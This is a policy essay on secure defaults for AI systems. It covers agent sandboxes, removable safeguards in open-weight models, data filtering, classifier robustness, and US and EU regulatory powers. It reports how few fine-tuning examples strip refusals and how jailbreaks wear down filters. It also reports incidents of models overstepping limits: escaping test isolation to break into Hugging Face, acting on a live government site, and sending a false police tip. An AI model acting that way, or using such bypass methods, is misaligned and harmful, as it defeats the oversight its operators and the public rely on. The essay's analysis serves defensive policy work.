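- Commands can't use the network until someone allows it, preferably for named addresses only.
- The agent can change files only in folders that the user has chosen.
- If an action needs approval and nobody can be reached, the agent doesn't take it.
- An update can't widen the agent's access without the consent of the user or an administrator.

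An inspector could check the first four on a fresh installation and the last by installing an update. The network restriction would probably be the most disruptive, because programmers constantly download other people's code. But OpenAI already ships Codex with this restriction, and its own staff use a list of expected addresses and approve unfamiliar ones.

"Least privilege", which ETSI's standard already requires, is too vague to serve as a rule by itself, because a maker can claim that a general assistant needs access to almost everything. Requiring approval for every action would be easy to check, but people ignore or turn off such prompts. A rule could instead require approval only for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or permanently deleting files, and let a sandbox or automatic reviewer handle the rest.

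Anthropic and OpenAI now test their automatic reviewers on different cases, so a common test like the one for content filters would suit them too. Outsiders should keep some of the cases secret, as Apollo Research did when it tested auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks that Apollo had shared, the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed.

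## Open-weight models, whose defaults the recipient can remove

Anthropic could strengthen its classifier for every customer because it runs the classifier itself. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Someone who downloads the model chooses the program that runs it and that program's settings, and can retrain the weights, so they can remove any default the company set.

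The publisher can't take an open-weight model back either. Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the commerce secretary's letter. If it had published the weights, it could have deleted them from its own website, but existing copies would have kept working. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares how developers and governments handle open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model with open weights.

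### Filters and refusals

In August 2022, Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. The usual software for running it came with a "safety checker", a separate model that compared each finished image with a list of mostly sexual concepts. If an image matched, a widely used version of the software replaced it with a black rectangle. The checker was free and already on, so it was a secure default. But the image model worked just as well without it, and users could turn it off with one setting.

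Like any adjustable filter, it helped users avoid such images but did little to stop anyone who wanted to make them.

Refusals trained into a language model are a little harder to remove, since no setting controls them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. It also cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough.

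Refusals are this fragile because the training behind them mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. The model learns to decline questions it could still answer, and a little more training gets it to answer them. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with limited success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights.

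Some open-weight models are released with few refusals for recipients to remove. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a model that had never learned dangerous material. This is secure design rather than a secure default, because there is no protection to switch off. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and removed text related to biological threats from some versions' training data.

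The filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training data passed this stage. A small classifier could then review the rest and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged. In the last part of training, which uses higher-quality text, this removed 9.36% of documents, compared with 4.96% when the classifier was used. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

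The researchers tested the models with a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. They had trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models knew much less of this material and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with only the usual later safeguards could withstand. That is a large improvement, but the attack was still cheap compared with the original training:

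300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

An attacker with more money and a good collection of texts might therefore still teach the model what its developer left out.

A simpler method is to put the missing information in the prompt, for example with a search tool. The filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering would therefore do more to stop a novice who doesn't know which papers to look for than an expert who already has them.

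It is also uncertain how well the result applies to frontier models. The test model was small and deliberately not trained to compete with the best of its size, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because exploiting a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as fixing it, and a model that had learned none of it would be a poor programmer.

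When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, its filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and two weeks later the company released a version trained with a looser filter.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The harm from removing a safeguard depends on what the model can do without it. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

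The gap in hacking ability is probably somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI rated one of the two, GLM-5.2, less favorably. It judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

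Public tests may also overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, since test questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

A gap of six or seven months is short compared with the time it takes to secure old software. In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at hacking to sell to the public. If the same gap applied to that model, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. The real date may be later, because Mythos Preview may have been further ahead than the models Epoch AI compared.

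Attackers don't need the best model to do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users. Automatic updates, one of the oldest secure defaults, can't protect users during that interval.

### Whether to restrict releases

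On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards on such releases and describes open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, with a rigorous risk assessment determining how openly a developer may release each model.

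The best argument for such checks is the harm a mistake can cause. Suppose a newly discovered misuse of a model causes $1 million of harm a day (an invented figure). If the provider hosts the model and blocks the misuse after ten days, the harm totals $10 million. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defenders adapt, and would total $365 million if that took a year. A developer should therefore need much better evidence to publish weights than to offer the same model as a service.

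The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, seems to lean the same way. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records him telling MPs on 30 November that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Burnham's first principle for AI safety was that people must be able to tell when a system is going wrong and intervene. Nobody else can do either when someone runs a model at home. But he did not mention open-weight models when he set out his principles, so it is unclear whether he would restrict them.

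The restriction might fall on the wrong developers. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more open weights. The United States would face a similar problem if it stopped American companies from publishing weights, because Americans could still download GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Epoch AI ranks first among open-weight models for hacking ability.

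Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader case against restricting open weights. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of these chips. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so without open weights they have to send their data to a foreign provider and accept its terms. Gomes expects restrictions to drive people towards unapproved tools and less supervised suppliers, making their use of AI harder for officials to monitor.

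The claim about power is convincing. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 because one government objected, a Brazilian hospital that relied on the model would have had no say, while one running an open-weight model on its own computers would have been unaffected.

The claim that restriction pushes risk elsewhere has weaker support. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around bans on things that already exist. If a developer never publishes a model, people can't download it, although they might steal it or wait for a rival to catch up.

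An open-weight rival to Mythos may appear soon. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. But a delay of several months can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The Decoder reported that AISI had warned that defenders have less time to prepare as open-weight models close the gap.

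Restricting open-weight models also has drawbacks for defenders. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can modify these models for their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. A security team can use one to study an attack without sending confidential files to a provider or having a filter refuse its questions. The health charity whose material triggered Azure's filters could run an open-weight model without a filter or an account manager.

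Gomes proposes keeping models open and putting the controls in hardware. Chips would record training runs and limit the computing power available to anyone who wouldn't have their work verified, under an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older chips without these features and the threat to civil liberties. But if, as the paper's own evidence indicates, someone can remove a model's refusals in minutes with a few dozen examples, a limit on computing power would have to be extremely low to stop them, and would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

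The strongest case for withholding weights therefore covers only models that would give people a seriously dangerous ability they can't already download. One careless developer can lower this test for everyone, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's standard for jailbreaks. But blocking the release of an ability that is already public would deprive users of a lot and protect hardly anyone.

### Duties that remain possible

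Most open-weight models would pass that test, and their publishers could still have duties. Some of these duties do nothing about a person who downloads the model and runs it privately:

| Duty | Who carries it out | Effect on a private user |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developer | Can keep a dangerous model from reaching them |
| Safe reference settings | Developer | Protects them until they change the settings |
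| Documentation | Developer | Informs them if they read it |
| Filters and checks for abuse | Companies that run models for others | None |
| Product safety duties | Deployer | None unless they supply the model to others |

Only the first can stop a determined misuser, and only if the developer tests what the model can do without its refusals, since the misuser will remove them. OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's hosted model o3. Such a test can't account for better tools that may later let people do more with the same weights.

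Safe reference settings are for people who don't want to misuse the model. Suppose the group of clinics runs its chatbot on its own computers to keep patients' data in-house. The developer could supply a package with a filter turned on and the agent's ability to run commands and access the network turned off. A busy technician would probably leave those settings alone. If a company sells the package in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act may require some of these defaults from December 2027.

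The documentation should state which protections are in the weights and which depend on surrounding software. Otherwise the technician might download the weights alone and assume the filter came with them. The documentation should also describe how the model behaves without the filter, so that the clinics know what risks they would be accepting if they removed it.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can do much more, because they control the servers. They can put a classifier in front of GLM-5.3 as easily as in front of a closed model, whatever Z.ai chose to do. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require these companies, along with developers, deployers and users, to secure the systems they control. The proposal would add costs for companies that compete with OpenAI by running free models, but they are able to meet the requirement.

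A private user with enough hardware can avoid hosting companies altogether. The largest open-weight models need far more than a home computer, so for now many people who want the best ones have to rent access. The protection this provides won't last long, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If open-weight models take four to seven months to reach a given ability, and models that run on home computers take twelve, filters at hosting companies offer protection for the five to eight months in between.

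The law can also apply to deployers, but EU guidance on the AI Act leaves a gap. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The guidance sets the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.05% as much text as the original training. A company could therefore remove a model's refusals and offer the result to the public without becoming its provider under this rule, although other laws might apply to its product.

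A better rule would depend on what the change removes. Anyone who removed a model's safeguards and supplied the modified model to others would have to test it and take responsibility for it, as the original developer does. Someone who removed the safeguards but didn't share the model would still be subject only to the criminal law on how they used it.

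## What the cases share and what could be required of providers and deployers

In all ten cases, a default lasts only as long as whoever runs the software wants to keep it, unless an outsider can check it and penalize its removal. Open-weight models are the extreme case of this pattern.

| Case | Who sets the default | Who can change it | How outsiders check | What enforces it | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
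| Vendors' own defaults | Vendor | Usually the customer | Opening a new account; vendors' figures | Nothing | MFA stopped 98.6% of attacks with stolen passwords; macro attackers switched methods |
| Pledges | Vendor | Vendor or customer | Progress reports | Reputation | Few reports, and little sign of changes that companies had not already planned |
| US purchasing rules | Vendor, on the agency's terms | Agency | Signed forms, SBOMs | Loss of the contract | Government withdrew the general rule in 2026; no figures on its effect |
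| Product law | Maker, within the law | Usually the owner | Comparing passwords; reading risk assessments | Fines, recalls | Little data; the EU's main duties start in December 2027 |
| Liability | Vendor | Depends on the contract | Evidence in court | Compensation | US vendors rarely pay |
| Azure and Gemini filters | Provider | Any Gemini developer; approved Azure customers | Test prompts | Provider's own rules | No public test with the filters on and then off |
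| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic, for vetted customers | Bug bounty, government tests | Anthropic; briefly, export controls | Amazon got past the filters within days |
| Filters required by law | Provider | Provider, within the law | Question banks in China; investigations in the EU | Registration; fines | Nine of ten nudification sites online on the EU ban's first day |
| Agent tools | Agent's maker | User or employer | Fresh installations, staged attacks | Mostly nothing | Testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands; a classifier blocked 89% |
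| Open-weight models | Publisher | Anyone who downloads the model | Tests of the weights | Little after download | A few dozen examples can remove refusals |

### A password and a classifier

An inspector who compares the factory passwords of two cameras will get the same answer next year. A safety classifier's results are less stable, because it makes a fresh judgement about every request. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 wordings will probably succeed:

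1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The filter's score also goes out of date. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests in January. By June a jailbreak that works half the time has spread online, and 10% of harmful requests use it. The classifier now blocks (0.90 × 99%) + (0.10 × 50%), or about 94%. Nearly six times as many harmful requests get through, although the provider hasn't changed anything. (All these figures are invented.)

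Legislators should therefore write separate rules for how a filter is set and how well it works. An inspector can look up whether a filter is on and who may turn it off, much as with a password. Measuring how much the filter stops requires a test, repeated a few months later. Some AI defaults need only the first kind of rule. For example, an agent either can or can't reach the network when installed, so tool settings suit a strict mandate better than most content filters do.

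### What US authorities can require

Several American authorities already have some power over AI models, but few can order a company to ship a particular default:

| Power | Can it compel a particular default? |
|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No. Review is voluntary |
| Export controls | Not directly, though they can keep a model off the market until its maker fixes something |
| October 2026 incident reporting | No. Developers must disclose incidents and remedy harm |
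| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Possibly, for one company at a time |
| California's SB 53 | Only a default that the company has itself promised |
| New York's RAISE Act | No. It mainly requires disclosure |
| California's companion chatbot law | Yes, for a few settings |

The executive order, signed at the start of June, lets developers submit certain frontier models for a government review of up to 30 days and creates no licence. Staff at IAPS, a think tank, noted that it focuses on cybersecurity and includes classified benchmarks of what models can do. The public may therefore never learn how a model scored. Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, asked whether a voluntary framework could become coercive in practice. Less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, and it lifted them after Anthropic had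 trained a stronger classifier. This was close to ordering Anthropic to improve the classifier, but without a published standard. Developers will probably remember this when deciding whether to volunteer for review.

The reporting rules followed Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this an obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

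Within days, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a "control incident", their central term, occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The term excludes incidents caused primarily by an attacker directing the agent, for example by prompt injection. It presumably also excludes cases where a customer switches off a filter and misuses the model. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which could eventually show which safeguards most often come close to failing.

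The FTC has the longest record on insecure defaults. It can act against "unfair" practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Its 2016 settlement with the router maker ASUS, which had set both the username and password on every router to "admin", required 20 years of independent security audits. The FTC could try the same approach against a chatbot company that left a child-safety filter off, but it would have to prove the injury.

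SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can also penalise a company for breaking its own framework. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that biology filters stay on for everyone outside a vetting programme, California could enforce that promise until Anthropic changed the framework. Anthropic could do so by publishing the new version and its reasons. These duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a company's revenue for the year.

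New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that clause. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the emphasis on disclosure in California, New York and Illinois, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This is a good argument against writing a filter's threshold into a statute, but it is much weaker against a requirement that the filter be on by default.

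California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, shows that a state can go further. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also, "by default", remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. This is an ordinary secure default, and a parent or inspector could check it by timing the reminders.

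Congress hasn't passed a comparable federal law on frontier models. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, earlier that month.

### What the EU can require

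The European Union's AI Act has stronger powers. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its provider from these requirements.

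The Act doesn't list the filters a model must have, but the Commission's AI Office, which has had full enforcement powers since August 2026, can demand documents and test a model itself. If a test raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU can therefore compel one provider to adopt a particular safeguard after an investigation, but apart from the nudification ban it has no general rule about which safeguards models must have by default.

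The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests measures such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving only vetted users access at first. Signers must choose measures that are robust against attempts to get around them. They also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave (Chan 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, GovAI). A regulator could compare that description with what the model does when a new customer first uses it. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

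The American and European disclosure duties are similar enough that one document can serve both. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI wrote a single safety framework in response to SB 53 and cited the EU code in it.

### Would a compulsory filter violate free speech?

A law that makes a chatbot refuse certain questions limits what people can read, so in the United States someone would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. If a law targets particular content, the government usually has to show that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws meet that test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children having sex.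 Congress therefore couldn't simply copy the EU's ban on sexual images of invented children, although it can prohibit obscene ones.

Providers could also claim that the answers are their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choice of which posts to show as expression, and training a model to answer in a certain way looks like a similar choice. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the protection may be weaker when a company leaves such choices to an AI tool. The Court hasn't decided whether a model's output is speech, and Judge Conway left the question open in the Character.AI case.

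One of the three main replies from supporters of compulsory filters is that some instructions are part of a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and an AI company would not concede that.

A second reply is that the law can regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. This reasoning fits AI agents well, since a rule that commands can't use the network until the user allows it doesn't regulate anyone's opinions.

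The third reply relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied a more lenient test because the law burdened adults only incidentally. A state could defend age checks on chatbots in the same way. A rule that adults need approval to read lawful material, such as a published paper on toxins, would be harder to defend, so the approval requirement may be more vulnerable in court than the filter.

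Even disclosure requirements have legal limits. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court held that California probably couldn't force social networks to report how they define categories such as hate speech. Requiring providers to publish the share of weapons questions a model answers is legally safer, because they would be reporting a fact rather than an opinion on a contested subject.

### Four proposals for reform

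OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before release, once it has the staff to do so. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, and undergo a yearly outside audit. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

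The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, points out that OpenAI offered a complete framework while federal policymakers were still looking for one. The plan suits OpenAI in some respects, since a single federal law would be cheaper to follow than three state laws and would leave every release decision with the company. But it would also help with defaults, because OpenAI wants federal agencies to use only models that have had a recognised evaluation, and evaluators would have to test the system as deployed, with its safeguards, instead of the bare model. OpenAI's October sequel would add a duty for developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure whatever they control. That division is sensible, though users can't secure much if the app's maker hides the settings.

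The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, would start from established security practice. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that new laws should close gaps in existing law and focus on risks that incidents have already demonstrated. They think stronger sandboxes and monitoring could have prevented or limited the most serious recent incident. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, add that AI developers failed to notice most such incidents until long afterwards. Of the four proposals, the EFF's is the most practical for agents, because engineers already know how to build sandboxes and inspectors know how to check them. It would help much less when a model, working as designed, gives someone instructions for making poison.

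*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead author, supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government verifies their claims. The study accepts that early rules could entrench bad policy, and proposes using disclosure to gather evidence for better rules. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The drawback of this approach is that the company still picks the default, and the state can only check whether the company did what it said.

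Of the four, only the UK Commons committee puts irreversible releases in a separate category with stronger safeguards. That is reasonable, because a yearly audit comes too late once a model's weights have been published.

These proposals mostly fit together. Mandatory tests would measure performance, security practice would supply specific defaults for agents, and disclosure would reveal changes. As described, none requires a provider to keep a named filter on for every customer.

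### A sample rule

The following rule would. It is an illustration, not a quotation from any law or bill:

1. **Start on.** A provider must release a frontier model with safeguards on against help with biological and chemical weapons, help with attacks on computer systems, and sexual images of real people without their consent. An agent must start without network access or the power to delete files permanently.
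2. **Approve and log.** A customer may have a safeguard against misuse removed only with the approval of the company that operates it. The company must record who asked, why, who approved the request and when the approval ends, which can't be more than a year later. Users may change an agent's tool settings themselves after a clear warning.
3. **Test.** Every six months, and after any major change, an outside tester must measure how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the safeguards block. The provider must publish both figures.

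Suppose a poison-control centre builds an app for its nurses, and the chemical weapons filter keeps blocking their questions about nerve agents. The centre applies to the provider, which confirms that it is a real medical service and removes the filter for the nurses' accounts only. A regulator can later read the record of this exception and count how many other customers have the filter off. No provider seems to publish that number today.

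The rule works less well further from the provider's own servers:

| Party | What it would have to do | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Keep the safeguards on, vet requests, pay for tests | A filter can be on and still stop very little |
| Cloud host | Run the developer's safeguards, or add its own if there are none | Each company may assume that the other has vetted the customer |
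| App maker | Apply for exceptions; start tools in restricted mode | It can add software that bypasses the agent's own checks |
| Publisher of weights | Supply a package with the safeguards on | Nobody needs approval to change a downloaded copy |

Requiring providers to publish error rates would help, but the rule sets no minimum standard, so a careless company could publish a poor result and change nothing. A legislature could add a minimum, as China did, but would need to raise it as attacks and models changed. A test of single prompts would also miss an attacker who split a forbidden task into questions that look harmless one at a time.

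A cloud host's role depends on the contract. Microsoft approves changes to Azure's filters on OpenAI's models, while the Claude models it offers rely on Anthropic's safeguards. The rule therefore makes the operator of each safeguard responsible for it. If a host runs GLM-5.3, whose developer has no role in the service, the host has to supply the filter and do the vetting. It would lose some customers to hosts in countries without the rule.

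An app maker can formally comply and still undo the protection, as OpenClaw does when it skips Claude's permission prompts in YOLO mode. A fourth clause could prohibit this for commercial products. It would be hard to apply to volunteers who publish free code, so it would probably need an exemption like the one for open-source software in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

For a publisher of weights, the second clause is useless and the third is misleading, because a good refusal score is little evidence of how a retrained copy will behave. It would suit such a publisher better to have an outside party test the model before release with its refusals removed.

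Testing also raises the question of who pays. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR used $400,000 of tokens, on credits OpenAI paid for, to investigate one incident involving OpenAI's models. If a routine test cost as much, which it might not, two a year would take 0.16% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million and 16% if it were $5 million. A regulator could collect a fee based on revenue and assign the testers, so that no company picks its own. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, which would at least establish who is qualified.

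### Models that stay inside the company

Every clause of the sample rule applies only once a model is released, so a company could run its newest model internally for months with every safeguard off. Sometimes it has to turn safeguards off, because testers can't measure a model's full hacking ability while a filter blocks it. In 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

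Existing law covers developers' internal use of AI only lightly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that certified outsiders periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

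Inside a company, a model's operator may have a good reason to turn off the content filters, so the useful defaults are the ones EFF recommends, sandboxes and monitoring. Monitoring matters as much as the sandbox. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Hoefer writes that the company didn't detect it until late September. An internal rule could require that a model with its filters off have no access to the open internet and that someone review its logs within a day.
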